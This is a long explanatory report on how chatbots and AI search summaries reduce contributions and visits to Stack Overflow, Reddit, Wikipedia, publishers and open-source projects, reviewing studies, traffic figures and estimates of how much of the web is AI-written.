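When a programmer asks a chatbot about an error instead of posting a question on Stack Overflow, nobody else can read the question or the answer. This is private substitution, the use of an AI model in place of a public site.

If a programmer asks a chatbot instead of posting her question on a public site, nobody there answers it or corrects a bad answer. People who search for the same error months later find no page about it. If she never joins the site, it also loses any answers she might later have written.

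When someone gets an answer from a chatbot and doesn't publish it, the loss to others depends on where the answer came from. If the model learned it from documentation or old forum threads, the next person can get it from a chatbot too and loses very little. The loss is larger when the answer is new. Suppose a software update breaks something in a way that nobody has written about, and a programmer using a chatbot needs 40 minutes of trial and error to find the fix. Another 500 people then run into the same problem. If she publishes the fix and each of them spends two minutes reading it, the total time spent, including hers, is about 17 hours. If she doesn't, and each of them repeats the 40 minutes, the total is 334 hours. A better chatbot would narrow the gap by finding the fix faster.

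The company that runs the chatbot may also learn from users' chats. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, point out that this gives the company data its competitors can't get. A fix from a chat might then appear in a later model, but as a club good, available only to that company's users.

### The fall in questions

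Many of the questions people ask chatbots would never have reached a forum, because the people asking would have found an existing answer or given up. The number of chats is therefore a poor measure of how many forum contributions are lost, and the number of new public questions is a better one.

| Month | New questions on Stack Overflow | Average fall per year since the row above |
|---|---|---|
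| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,000 | |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT's release) | 108,563 | 7% |
| December 2024 | 25,566 | 50% |
| July 2026 | 1,304 | 85% |

The figures for 2022 and 2024 come from *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Those for 2014 and 2026 come from the site's public database, as reported in *Stack Overflow快死了，新提问竟比内测时还少* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site Huxiu. *I Forgot About the Website I Used to Live On*, a programmer's blog post, gives a slightly higher count of 1,346 questions for July 2026, or 43 a day. By late October the count was below 1,000 a month, according to *The Ghost Town Graph* (Hermes, 2026), a post from an automated blog account that cites a query of the same database.

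The archive of about 24 million questions is still there. The flow has almost stopped.

### How much of the fall did ChatGPT cause?

Questions had been falling for more than eight years before ChatGPT, so a plain before-and-after comparison would blame the chatbot for some of a decline that was already under way. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change over the same period in an unaffected one. They added up the questions and answers posted each week on Stack Overflow and four similar sites from January 2022 to May 2023. Two of the four serve programmers in Russia and China, where ChatGPT wasn't officially available. The other two are for university and research mathematics, which the free version of ChatGPT was bad at.

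Stack Overflow's weekly posts fell from about 60,000 to 40,000 within six months of ChatGPT's release, nearly three years' decline at the earlier rate of about 7,000 a year. Compared with mathematics sites and with Russian and Chinese programming sites, where access to ChatGPT was restricted, posts were down 15 percent on average over the six months and about 25 percent by the end of April 2023. The researchers regard 25 percent as a lower bound, because some Russian and Chinese programmers got around the restrictions and ChatGPT probably reduced questions on the mathematics sites too. The war in Ukraine might have affected the Russian site in other ways, but the result held without the Russian and Chinese sites.

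Questions alone fell by only about 10 percent on average, an estimate on the edge of statistical significance. If it is right, answers fell by more than questions, which is surprising because the people asking are the ones who can switch to a chatbot. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues suggest that answering had become less rewarding because fewer developers were around to notice a good answer.

Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, also found a sharp fall using different comparisons. They estimated how many visitors Stack Overflow would have had without ChatGPT from a weighted mix of other popular websites whose combined traffic had closely tracked the site's before ChatGPT. By March 2023, Stack Overflow had about a million fewer visitors a day than estimated, a 12 percent shortfall. Questions on the 50 most popular topics had also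 dropped compared with the same months a year earlier.

Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, argue that estimates like these can mistake an existing trend for an effect of AI. They ran their own analysis of Reddit, a large collection of discussion groups, as if ChatGPT had come out on each of 66 earlier dates. Although ChatGPT could not have had any effect then, they found "effects" as large as the published ones. They also object that comparing Stack Overflow with other websites doesn't separate the effect of ChatGPT from anything else that happened only to Stack Overflow.

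The objection is fair, but it casts more doubt on the size of the estimates than on their direction. The false effects came from Reddit groups, which had been drifting apart for years. Stack Overflow and its comparison sites had moved together in 2022, and del Rio-Chanona and colleagues' result held when they allowed each site its own trend.

Several factors affected only or mainly Stack Overflow. Huxiu blames strict moderation, which it dates from 2014, and reports that nearly half of new users' questions were closed or marked down. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?* adds that programmers began moving to video tutorials and, from about 2020, to Discord and Telegram groups that were more relaxed about questions. These factors are good explanations for a slow decline, but none changed suddenly in the winter of 2022. If questions had kept falling by 10 percent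 a year, roughly the rate for posts between 2016 and 2022, the site would still have received about 74,000 in July 2026.

Moderation may have increased ChatGPT's effect, though. People who had been putting up with an unfriendly site now had an alternative, and a friendlier site might have kept more of them.

Nobody has a clean estimate of chatbots' effect on contributions after mid-2023. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues chose not to extend their analysis because good models had become available in Russia and China and had improved at mathematics, which left no unaffected sites for comparison. Part of the later collapse in questions probably happened because the community was shrinking, which can discourage the people who remain, as it seems to have done on Chinese Wikipedia. People asking chatbots instead may have started that process without directly accounting for every question lost since.

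### Did the site lose only easy questions?

The public would have lost little if chatbots had replaced only beginners' questions that the archive already answered. But duplicates make up only about 3 percent of posts, so they can't explain much of the fall. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also checked the votes that posts received in their first five weeks. The share of posts with negative scores should have dropped if ChatGPT had mainly replaced bad questions, but it didn't.

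The remaining questions did get harder over a longer period. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to sort 54,600 questions from 2020 to 2025 by difficulty. Basic questions fell from about a third before ChatGPT to about 7 percent three years after it, while advanced questions rose from 15 percent to 54 percent. The easy questions disappeared mainly from popular topics, where models had plenty of text to learn from. Neha Sharma of the Wharton business school measured novelty instead. According to Knowledge at Wharton, she found that previously unseen types of question reached 40.9 percent of posts within seven months of ChatGPT's release, the highest share between 2020 and 2023.

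These are shares of a shrinking total, and the number of advanced questions has fallen too. If 15 percent of the questions in November 2022 were advanced, the site received about 16,000 advanced questions that month. In July 2026 it received only 1,304 questions of any kind, so the number of advanced ones would have fallen by at least 92 percent. The 15 percent may be wrong for the whole site, because it comes mostly from questions about the programming language Python and relies on an AI model's judgement of difficulty. But even if the true share was 5 percent, the fall would be at least about three quarters.

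Stack Overflow's account is more positive. In the company's 2026 survey of developers, 64 percent said they visited the site less often for simple questions. Its head of community, quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), added that developers report asking more advanced questions and using the site to check AI answers. More than 30,000 people took the survey, according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026). People who had stopped using the site were probably less likely to take part, and the few who stayed may well be asking harder questions.

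The same person also argued that the site's knowledge now reaches people through AI models, so fewer visits don't mean the knowledge has gone. This is true of the archive, but a model can't learn about a problem that first appeared in 2026 from an answer that nobody posted.

### Who stopped contributing?

Readers would quickly notice if a site lost its experts, who write many of the answers. Losing newcomers would matter more in the long run, since some of them become regulars.

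Early studies disagree about how much newcomers to Stack Overflow cut back. Burtch and colleagues found that the average age of the accounts asking questions rose steadily after ChatGPT's release, which suggests that newer users were leaving. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues grouped posts by how many the user had written before. Relative to comparison sites, posts by first-timers fell by 8 percent, posts by people with between 1 and 100 earlier posts by a little over 20 percent, and posts by people with more than 100 by 15 percent. The choice of comparison may explain the disagreement. Burtch and colleagues compared Stack Overflow with itself a year earlier, while del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared it with other sites. If first-time posting was also falling on those sites, their comparison would hide part of the drop on Stack Overflow.

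*Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (Kim, Vitale and colleagues, 2026) followed 926,739 existing users of the site through the year before ChatGPT's release and the year after. About 95 percent had posted fewer than ten times in the first year, so the study concentrated on the rest. It called people "consumers" if at least 80 percent of their posts were questions (1.2 percent of all users) and "producers" if at least 80 percent were answers (2.2 percent of all users).

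Consumers asked fewer questions after the release. Producers asked about as many as before but wrote fewer answers, with an immediate drop of about 0.2 a week per person from about 3.8. Surprisingly, consumers appeared to write more answers, by nearly 0.2 a week from about 1.1. Kim and colleagues think AI may have helped people who wanted to contribute but lacked the knowledge or confidence. Consumers' answers also became more like ChatGPT's, which fits this explanation.

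Their breakdown of who was answering makes this look much less like growth. Among the consumers, 7,308 wrote at least one answer in the year before ChatGPT, but only 3,413 did in the year after. In the second group, 2,802 had also answered the year before and wrote almost exactly as much as they had then, while the other 611 were new to answering. The average rose largely because occasional answerers stopped. Some would have stopped without ChatGPT, since the researchers chose them for being active in the first year, but this is still weak evidence that chatbots turn askers into answerers.

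The acceptance rate for consumers' answers, meaning the share that askers marked as accepted, also fell by 2 percentage points immediately and kept falling, while the rate for producers' answers rose by about 2 points. Stack Overflow banned AI-written answers five days after ChatGPT's release, and the ban could have affected all of these results.

*When Effort Stops Signalling*, a working paper by Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland, focuses on experts. It follows 24,304 Stack Overflow contributors over 17 months, according to InfrastructureNews' *Non-expert contributions look increasingly similar* (2026). Users with little reputation tended to leave first, but high-reputation users left at an increasing rate that gradually closed the gap. Departures among the others didn't speed up in the same way.

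Ching's explanation is "signal compression". When anyone can produce an expert-looking answer in seconds, a good answer no longer shows that its author knows anything, so people who spent years acquiring that knowledge have less reason to display it. This lowers r, the reputation motive in the earlier inequality, which is consistent with producers writing fewer answers.

Ching's explanation fits less well with producers' answers being accepted more often. If askers could no longer tell experts from people pasting in chatbot output, the gap in acceptance should have narrowed, but it widened. Experts may also have had simpler reasons to leave. Fewer people were asking questions, the site's volunteer moderators went on strike in 2023 over its AI policy, and some users protested in 2024 when the company made a deal with OpenAI. Ching's finding that experts' departures sped up is better supported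 than his explanation for it.

### Which communities held up?

Burtch and colleagues ran the same analysis on Reddit groups about the same programming topics as Stack Overflow's and found no fall in posts. They attribute this to "social fabric", meaning that people go to Reddit partly for one another's company, which a chatbot doesn't replace. Stack Overflow, by contrast, discouraged anything except questions and answers.

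Reddit's programming groups contain a lot of news and chat, so they are an imperfect test of whether people still ask strangers for help. For a more direct test, Ibrahim and Zaki compared 26 groups where people want facts or instructions, such as those for legal advice, personal finance and technical support, with 90 hobby groups for things like knitting and houseplants. They counted posts in the six months after ChatGPT's release and in the same six months a year earlier. Posts in the advice groups rose by 5.1 percent relative to the hobby groups. That estimate is uncertain enough to be consistent with no change, but not with a fall of more than 3.4 percent.

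The number of posts could have held steady because AI-written posts replaced human ones. Ibrahim and Zaki ran detection software on 274,411 posts from before and after ChatGPT's release. The share written by AI rose by 2 to 3 percentage points more in the advice groups than in the hobby groups. That difference would have had to be 5.1 points to hide an 8.3 percent fall in human posts, the smallest fall reported for Reddit. Comments, which contain the advice, showed no extra AI writing.

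They also found that groups for idle curiosity, such as one where people ask for simple explanations, had already been shrinking by about 18 percent a year before ChatGPT's release. After the release, posts in those groups fell by 18 percent relative to the hobby groups. That trend could be mistaken for an effect of ChatGPT, because these are the questions people would be expected to take to a chatbot.

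Advice groups on Reddit kept their questions in ChatGPT's first six months, while Stack Overflow lost many. The wish for company can't fully explain the difference, because people go to a legal advice group for advice. Early ChatGPT was unusually good at short pieces of code, and a programmer can test an answer by running it. Someone with a difficult landlord can't check an answer so easily and may want to hear from a person who has been through it. Pang and colleagues surveyed 217 people and interviewed 11, and found that they used AI for convenience but still went to communities when a question was complex or ambiguous, or when trust mattered. The researchers recruited partly through online communities, so people who had given up on those communities are probably underrepresented. Models have also improved a lot since 2023, so what held for Reddit in those first six months may not hold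 now.

AI can also increase contributions. Kim and colleagues cite research by Shorakaei and others in which newcomers to Reddit posted more after ChatGPT's release in groups about factual topics, where AI can help with the writing. Some experts, however, posted less in groups with many loyal members. Ibrahim and Zaki cite an estimate that Google's AI Overviews raised comments by 12 percent in the Reddit groups that Google indexes, with no detectable change in posts. The University of Florida's Warrington College of Business describes a study by the university's Liangfei Qiu, who found that AI helped Stack Overflow users write more answers and make them more readable. People who relied heavily on AI took part less, which Qiu attributes to the effort of checking and reworking its output.

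### Has Wikipedia lost editors to chatbots?

People's use of chatbots in place of public sites should affect Wikipedia more slowly. Most people who ask a chatbot about the French Revolution instead of reading the article would never have edited it. Wikipedia loses a reader and a small chance that the reader would have become an editor.

Reeves, Yin and Simperl (2024), in *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement*, compared six Wikipedia language editions whose speakers mostly live in countries where ChatGPT is available with six whose speakers mostly live where it isn't. They found no evidence of an effect on edits or the number of editors. Page views may have grown a little less where people could use ChatGPT. They suggest that editing held up because, unlike reading, it is a social activity.

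An average over a whole encyclopedia could hide losses on the articles that a chatbot replaces best. Lyu, Siderius and colleagues (2025) looked for such losses in *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*. They collected English Wikipedia's 1,000 most-viewed articles for each month and kept the 2,206 created since January 2020. They had GPT-3.5, the model behind the free ChatGPT at the time, write an encyclopedia article from each title, and measured how similar the result was to the real one. They treated articles above the median similarity as replaceable by ChatGPT and used the rest as the comparison group.

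After ChatGPT's release, replaceable articles in their first six months clearly lost views relative to the others, about 29,000 a month. They also lost about seven edits a month, but that estimate is not statistically significant by the usual standard. Articles more than ten months old showed no sign of losing edits.

Even the loss of views is only relative, since views and edits of the replaceable articles barely changed after ChatGPT's release while those of the comparison articles rose. Lyu and colleagues infer that views and edits of the replaceable articles would also have risen without ChatGPT. But a year with a lot of big news could produce the same pattern even if nobody replaced Wikipedia with a chatbot. GPT-3.5 was trained on text up to September 2021, so it would have written poor imitations of articles about later events, and those articles would have landed in the comparison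 group.

Interviews suggest that AI changes who can edit Wikipedia successfully. Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which experienced editors used AI to edit new topics, while newcomers had AI-assisted edits rejected for breaking the site's guidelines. If this is common, AI helps newcomers write their first edits but makes those edits less likely to be accepted.

The evidence on editors is also early. Lyu and colleagues expect contributors to react more slowly than readers, and their data end in November 2023. Visits to Wikipedia from search engines have fallen since then, and any loss of new editors would take time to show.

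## What happens when AI answers replace visits to the source?

For about 30 years, websites and search engines had an informal deal. Sites let search engines' crawlers copy their pages to build an index. In return, the sites got visitors from search results, which showed a title, a line or two of text and a link. McKay and Spina (2026), in *AI is eating website traffic, websites are blocking AI*, call this deal the web's "social contract". A visitor might bring in advertising income, take out a subscription or, on Wikipedia, become an editor.

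AI answers let people use a source's material without visiting the source. A summary based on a Wikipedia article may reach more people than the article ever did, while fewer people open the article itself. This pattern, called the paradox of reuse, can reduce the visits that reward existing contributors and bring in new ones.

Showing part of a page can still lead readers to it. Google News showed headlines and short extracts, so readers had to click to get the story. When it shut down in Spain in December 2014, overall news reading fell by roughly 20 percent, according to research that Zhang, Cui and Zhang (2026) review in *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem*. An AI Overview can give the whole answer, leaving readers no reason to click.

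### How many visits has Wikipedia lost?

Google began testing AI Overviews on some American searches in March 2024, released them to all American users that May and expanded them to more than 100 countries by the end of October. Readers of English Wikipedia therefore tended to see them earlier than readers of the Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese or Portuguese editions. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, used this staggered rollout for a difference-in-differences comparison. They matched 52,262 popular English articles with their versions in those four languages, so that a change in public interest in a subject would probably affect both. Between late March and mid-August 2024, views of the English articles fell by about 15 percent relative to the others, or roughly 11.5 million a day across the sample.

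Other research repeats the 15 percent figure, including *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026), *When Search Eats the Web* (2026) and work by Zhang and her co-authors. But the figure depends heavily on the method, as the average daily views show.

| Average daily views per article | Before March 22, 2024 | After | Change in views | Change in percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
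| English | 1,458 | 1,216 | −242 | −16.6% |
| The four comparison languages | 153 | 133 | −21 | −13.5% |

Views fell by similar percentages in both groups. But Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan compared the falls in number of views, which gives a gap of about 221 views a day, or 15 percent of the English starting figure. Comparing the percentage falls gives a gap of about 3.5 percent.

One reason for counting views was that some publishers sell advertising by the view, but it is a weak way to isolate the effect of AI Overviews. Something that affected all languages, such as a summer dip, would normally reduce views of large and small pages by a similar percentage rather than a similar number of views. The comparison pages couldn't have lost 242 views a day, because they only had 153. The February version also estimated the proportional fall, at 3.5 percent by one method and 8.1 percent by another.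 The October estimates lie between the two and come from a much larger sample, using languages whose Wikipedias are closer in size to the English one.

The proportional estimates are probably too low for people who saw AI Overviews. Wikipedia publishes views by language, not by the reader's country, so the English figures include readers in places that didn't have the feature yet. Lost visits do less immediate harm to Wikipedia than to a newspaper, because Wikipedia sells no advertising. The harm comes later, when fewer readers become contributors. In the earlier example of a site that gains 200 regular contributors from 10 million readers, losing 5 percent of readers would mean gaining ten fewer contributors.

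### What happens on the search page?

In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) ran a randomised experiment, which gives stronger evidence about cause. In January and February 2026, 1,065 American Chrome users installed an extension that recorded their desktop browsing for two weeks. For one randomly chosen group, the extension deleted AI Overviews as the page loaded and moved the other results up. Another group used Google as normal.

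Google produced an overview for about 42 percent of searches. On those searches, people who saw the overview made 0.38 clicks on unpaid results per search, compared with 0.61 for people whose extension hid it. The overview therefore cut clicks by 38 percent. On searches that produced no overview, the two groups clicked equally often, as expected if the overview caused the difference. The drop was concentrated on pages with the overview at the top, and the first three results lost the most clicks. In a later account of the experiment, Agarwal and Sen reported a drop of 39.8 percent.

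Google disputes that its summaries hurt websites, arguing that they make searching easier, so people search more, and that their links send visitors who are more interested in what they find. Agarwal and Sen tested both claims and found that people searched as often with summaries as without them. With summaries, people who clicked through to a site spent about as long there and were no less likely to leave immediately. Links inside the summaries brought only about 8 percent of clicks, far too few to make up for the lost visits. Participants rated their search experience no better when they had the summaries.

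Two weeks is a short test of Google's first claim, because people might take months to discover that they can ask a search engine harder questions. The participants were also paid survey takers using desktop computers, and many searches happen on phones. But if each search with an overview brings 0.38 clicks instead of 0.61, people would have to make about 60 percent more such searches to make up for the lost clicks.

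The extension sent a third group in the experiment to AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style version of search. Many dropped out, and some installed other extensions to get around it. Those who stayed clicked through to websites much less than the group with ordinary search. But the people who stayed may have been unusually keen on AI, so their behaviour is only a hint of what would happen if Google made AI Mode the default.

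An earlier study of ordinary browsing found a similar relative difference. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed 68,879 Google searches that 900 American adults made in March 2025. About 18 percent of the searches produced an AI Overview. When a page had an overview, people clicked a search result on 8 percent of visits and a source cited in the overview on 1 percent. When it didn't, they clicked a search result on 15 percent of visits. They ended their browsing session on 26 percent of pages with an overview and 16 percent of pages without one.

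Fortune (2025) presented these Pew Research Center figures as proof that overviews were taking visits from websites. By themselves, the figures show only an association. Google is more likely to write an overview when the search is a question, and a person with a simple question may stop after finding one fact, with or without an overview. Chapekis and colleagues at Pew still found the difference after adjusting for the length and wording of the search and for each person's habits. The experiment makes it much more plausible that overviews caused the difference.

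### Why did Reddit gain?

Zhang and her co-authors estimate that Google's AI Overviews raised Reddit comments by 12 percent. They followed 105,012 Reddit communities from January 2024 to July 2025 and treated August 15, 2024, when Google extended the feature to six more countries, as the start of the effect. They used adult communities as the comparison group because Google bars them from its overviews but still lists them in ordinary search results. The number of people commenting rose by 12.4 percent relative to the adult communities.

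Zhang and her co-authors attribute the gain to the type of material. A summary can tell someone what the capital of France is, but someone who wants to know what living in Paris is like may follow the link and join the discussion. They used an AI model to sort the groups and found that comments increased 2.3 times as much in groups about opinions and experiences as in groups about facts. After Google launched AI Mode, which lets people ask follow-up questions, this advantage disappeared for comments and shrank by 59 percent for the number of commenters. So even a site full of personal experience may gain only while the AI gives short, fixed summaries.

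The Reddit result is about comments rather than visits, so it doesn't contradict the fall in clicks. A group could lose thousands of readers who never comment and still gain a few dozen who do. The adult groups are also an imperfect comparison, because anything that reduced their comments after August 2024, such as stricter age checks, would look like a gain for the other groups.

### Why do the estimates differ so much?

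| Study | What it compares | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan | All visits to English Wikipedia articles, relative to Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese versions | About 15% fewer when counted in views; 3.5% or 8.1% fewer in proportional terms |
| Agarwal and Sen | Unpaid clicks on searches that trigger an overview, with the overview shown or hidden | 38% fewer |
| Chapekis and colleagues | Visits to result pages that lead to a click on a result, with or without an overview | 8% compared with 15% |
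| Zhang and colleagues | Comments in Reddit groups that overviews can quote, relative to adult groups | 12% more |

Agarwal and Sen's 38 percent applies only to searches that show an overview, so it is compatible with a much smaller loss for Wikipedia. The Wikipedia estimates cover every visit to an article, including visits from links, bookmarks and searches without an overview. Suppose 18 percent of the searches that lead people to Wikipedia show an overview, the share that Chapekis and colleagues found for all searches, and that each overview cuts clicks by 38 percent. According to industry estimates, 70 to 80 percent of Wikipedia's visits come from search. If the share is three quarters, Wikipedia would lose 0.18 × 0.38 × 0.75, or about 5 percent, of its visits.

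That lies between the two proportional estimates, but it is only a rough illustration, since nobody knows how often searches that lead to Wikipedia show an overview. The frequency varies a lot with what people type. Xu and her co-authors ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and got an overview for 13.7 percent of them, but for 64.7 percent of those phrased as questions. The calculation is more useful for showing how the loss would grow as overviews became more common. If they appeared on 42 percent of searches, as they did for Agarwal and Sen's participants, the loss would be about 12 percent. A small average loss in the first months of the rollout is therefore weak evidence of the size of the loss now.

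### How many visitors do chatbots send?

Chatbots also link to websites when they search the web to answer a question. In *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026) measured how often people follow such links, using records of American households' desktop browsing from October 2024 to July 2025. ChatGPT sent users to another site in 5.4 percent of sessions, while Google did so in 31.1 percent of searches. Over the ten months, 74.4 percent of households that used ChatGPT never followed a link from it.

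Part of the difference is that people use ChatGPT for things that never involved a website, such as drafting an email. But a session can contain many questions, so the referral rate per question would be lower still. Weekly searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo rose briefly when a household started using ChatGPT and were down by about 39 percent after 20 to 30 weeks. Households chose when to start, so other changes in their lives may have contributed to the drop. When OpenAI gave web search to people without accounts in February 2025, existing users' ordinary searches did not fall overall, though households that had searched little beforehand cut theirs by about a third.

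Reference and technical sites got a larger share of ChatGPT's referrals than of Google's, and sites funded by advertising got a smaller share. But ChatGPT sends far fewer referrals in total. If ChatGPT sessions replaced Google searches one for one, a site such as Wikipedia would need its share of referrals to grow almost sixfold to keep the same number of visitors. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that ChatGPT's search volume had reached a fifth of Google's, so this no longer affects only a few early adopters.

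### What do crawlers cost?

Search engines used to copy a site's pages a couple of times for every visitor they sent in return. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, can count both the copying and the visits. The investor Tomasz Tunguz quotes a Cloudflare figure of 32,400 pages crawled for every referral from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The figure appears to date from 2025, before much of the recent growth in AI search. It also includes crawling for training, which isn't meant to send visitors to sites, and counts like this can miss visits from apps that don't identify themselves.

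Tunguz thinks serving these pages may not cost much if they are mostly text. For example, 32,400 pages of 100 kilobytes each come to roughly 3.2 gigabytes, which would cost 16 cents to deliver at five cents a gigabyte. If advertising pays $10 per thousand visits, the one visitor the site gets in return brings in one cent, so the site loses about 15 cents.

Crawlers cost a site more when it has many images or rarely read pages. A large site keeps copies of its popular pages close to readers, so those pages are cheap to serve. A crawler that works through the whole site also requests obscure pages, which the main servers have to send. That helps explain why crawlers account for so much of Wikimedia's most expensive traffic. Donations pay for this traffic, which leaves less money for the site's other needs.

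### Can missing visits shrink the supply of content?

More than half of the pages that AI Overviews cite carry display advertising, according to Xu and her co-authors, so a lost click often means lost income for the people who supplied the answer. In *AI and the Collapse of the www*, the economist Alex Chan (2026) models where this could lead. In the model, visits pay for content and produce evidence about which sources are good.

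In the model, an AI service affects how many visits reach the sites it draws on. It benefits immediately from keeping people on its own page, while the harm comes later, when sites have less money to replace old material. The service bears only part of that harm, because rival services and ordinary readers also lose the content. It therefore free-rides, as readers do, and sends sites fewer visitors than would be best for everyone, including its own future users.

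Losing visits can set off a continuing decline in content. Suppose an investigative article costs $600 to produce and attracts 80,000 visits, which bring in $800 at $10 per thousand. That pays for the next article and leaves $200. If AI answers take 38 percent of the visits, the article earns $496, enough to pay for only 83 percent of the next one. If the publisher has no other income and its budget shrinks by the same proportion each round, after five rounds it can afford less than 40 percent of what it started with. Chan calls such material "subcritical", meaning that it no longer pays for its own replacement.

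A page that costs $100 to write and gets the same traffic would still make a good profit after the same loss. Expensive material, such as original reporting or product tests, therefore disappears first. AI services need that material most, because they can't derive it from what is already online.

The decline in visits can speed up because search engines rely partly on what readers do to judge which sources are worth showing. When fewer people visit the sources, search engines have less evidence and ordinary search results get worse. More people then turn to AI answers, and visits fall further.

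Chan's result holds even when the content is truthful, the AI's answers are accurate and users behave rationally. Each person is right to take the quick answer, because one missing visit hardly matters to a publisher. Making AI answers more accurate therefore wouldn't solve the problem. Chan's remedies instead replace the lost income and the lost evidence about quality, for example by paying publishers royalties for the visitors they lose.

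The model shows that collapse is possible, not that it has begun. It applies best to publishers that depend on advertising, and less well to Wikipedia, whose volunteers earn nothing from visits. AI can also make content cheaper to produce. *Generative AI, Information Supply and Quality Online* (Krasowski, 2026) includes both this saving and the loss of traffic in a model where a creator publishes only if traffic covers the cost. In the example above, the cost of the article would have to fall to $496 for the publisher to break even. AI may well cut the cost that far for a travel guide, but it saves less when a reporter has to sit through a trial.

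Publishers can also leave the open web without closing down. In the model in *When Search Eats the Web*, the better publishers have alternatives outside the commons. Their work might survive under subscriptions or private contracts, but readers who can't pay would lose access to it, and what remained open would be worse on average.

### Coding agents and the people who maintain software

Open-source software projects lose visits too. Programmers used to read a free package's documentation before using it, ask questions, report faults and sometimes fix one. Some maintainers, the people who keep a package working, used this contact to sell support or a paid version. Others gained a reputation that helped their careers, or the satisfaction of knowing who used their work.

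A coding agent, an AI program that writes and runs code with little supervision, can choose a package, install it and work around its faults. The person who asked for the software may never learn the package's name. The paradox of reuse in software is that downloads can rise while questions, bug reports and sales fall.

According to Krasowski, Koren and colleagues (2026) found that "vibe coding", in which people describe a program in plain English and leave the code to an AI model, may reduce the future availability of open-source software. AI makes each package more useful because more people can build things with it, but it also reduces the direct contact with users that maintainers' rewards depend on. If the reward falls far enough, some people will stop maintaining their packages and others will never share theirs.

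This would affect some projects more than others. Companies that pay their own staff to maintain packages they depend on don't need visitors, and neither do programmers who write tools for themselves. Independent maintainers who live on support contracts or paid add-ons are the most exposed. Agents can do some of the maintenance, though, so a project might need less human time than before. Download counts would not show the damage, because agents can keep installing a package for years after its maintainer has stopped fixing it. A better warning sign would be packages with rising downloads but fewer active maintainers. Losing maintainers could matter quickly, because so few people write most of the widely used code.

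## How much of the web is AI-generated, and does it crowd out human work?

Chatbots and AI summaries take readers away from websites. Generative AI also adds to the web, because it can produce a page of fluent text or a finished picture for almost nothing. This can lead to content flooding, where generated material arrives faster than people can read or check it. Flooding could hurt human contributors even on a site that keeps all its visitors, because those visitors would spread their time over more pages.

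Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) made the most thorough estimate so far in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots taken between January 2019 and August 2026 by Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives a large part of the public web about once a month. They estimate that 24 percent of pages in August 2026 contained text that an AI model had written or revised, up from almost none before 2022. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

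The estimate covers pages with at least 500 characters of main text, or about 80 English words. It leaves out most social media and anything behind a login. It also doesn't distinguish pages that somebody wrote and then polished with a chatbot from pages that nobody read before they went online.

### How detector errors distort the count

Researchers can't see who wrote a page, so they rely on detectors, which are programs that look for patterns typical of AI writing. Detectors flag some human text by mistake (false positives) and miss some AI text.

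Visokay and colleagues measured false positives by running their detectors on pages archived before 2022, when AI had written very little of the web. Their main detector, Open Pangram, flagged 4.5 percent of the English pages and 28.5 percent of the pages that combined English with another language. The mistakes clustered on particular sites, so page templates may have caused them. The detector detected 72 percent of a standard collection of AI-written English texts.

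Suppose a detector with these error rates checks 1,000 pages:

| Pages that AI really wrote | Pages flagged, if all are English only | Pages flagged, if all are bilingual |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 285 |
| 100 | 113 | 329 |
| 500 | 383 | 503 |

In the second row, the detector correctly flags 72 of the 100 AI pages and wrongly flags about 41 of the 900 human ones, for a total of 113. A raw count of English pages therefore overstates the amount of AI text when its true share is below about 14 percent and understates it when the share is higher. On bilingual pages, a raw count would have shown a large amount of AI text even before ChatGPT existed.

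The errors are easy to undo if their rates are known:

true share = (share flagged − false-positive rate) ÷ (share of AI text caught − false-positive rate)

For the 100 AI pages in English, the formula gives (11.25 − 4.5) ÷ (72 − 4.5), or 10 percent, which is correct. Visokay and colleagues used a version in which the false-positive rate varied with a page's language, length and type of site.

The correction depends on the detector's error rates, which may have changed since 2021. The main analysis lets them change once. Most alternative versions gave between 22 and 24 percent, but in a small trial that let the false-positive rate drift gradually, the final estimate fell to between 9 and 22 percent. More flags could mean more AI text, or that human writing now looks more like AI writing to the detector. The second detector was little help in deciding between these explanations because it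 was almost uninformative on ordinary web pages. A quarter of the web is a reasonable estimate, but it is less certain than the published interval of 22.9 to 24.4 percent implies.

### Why other estimates range from 10 to 50 percent

For the Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran the same main detector on English pages from Common Crawl and did not correct for its errors. For *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, the marketing agency Graphite ran three detectors on about 55,000 English articles published since 2020.

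| Estimate | What it covers | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages, any language, August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages, August 2026 | 33% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | 35% |
| Graphite | English articles published in early 2026, if AI wrote most of the text | 50% |

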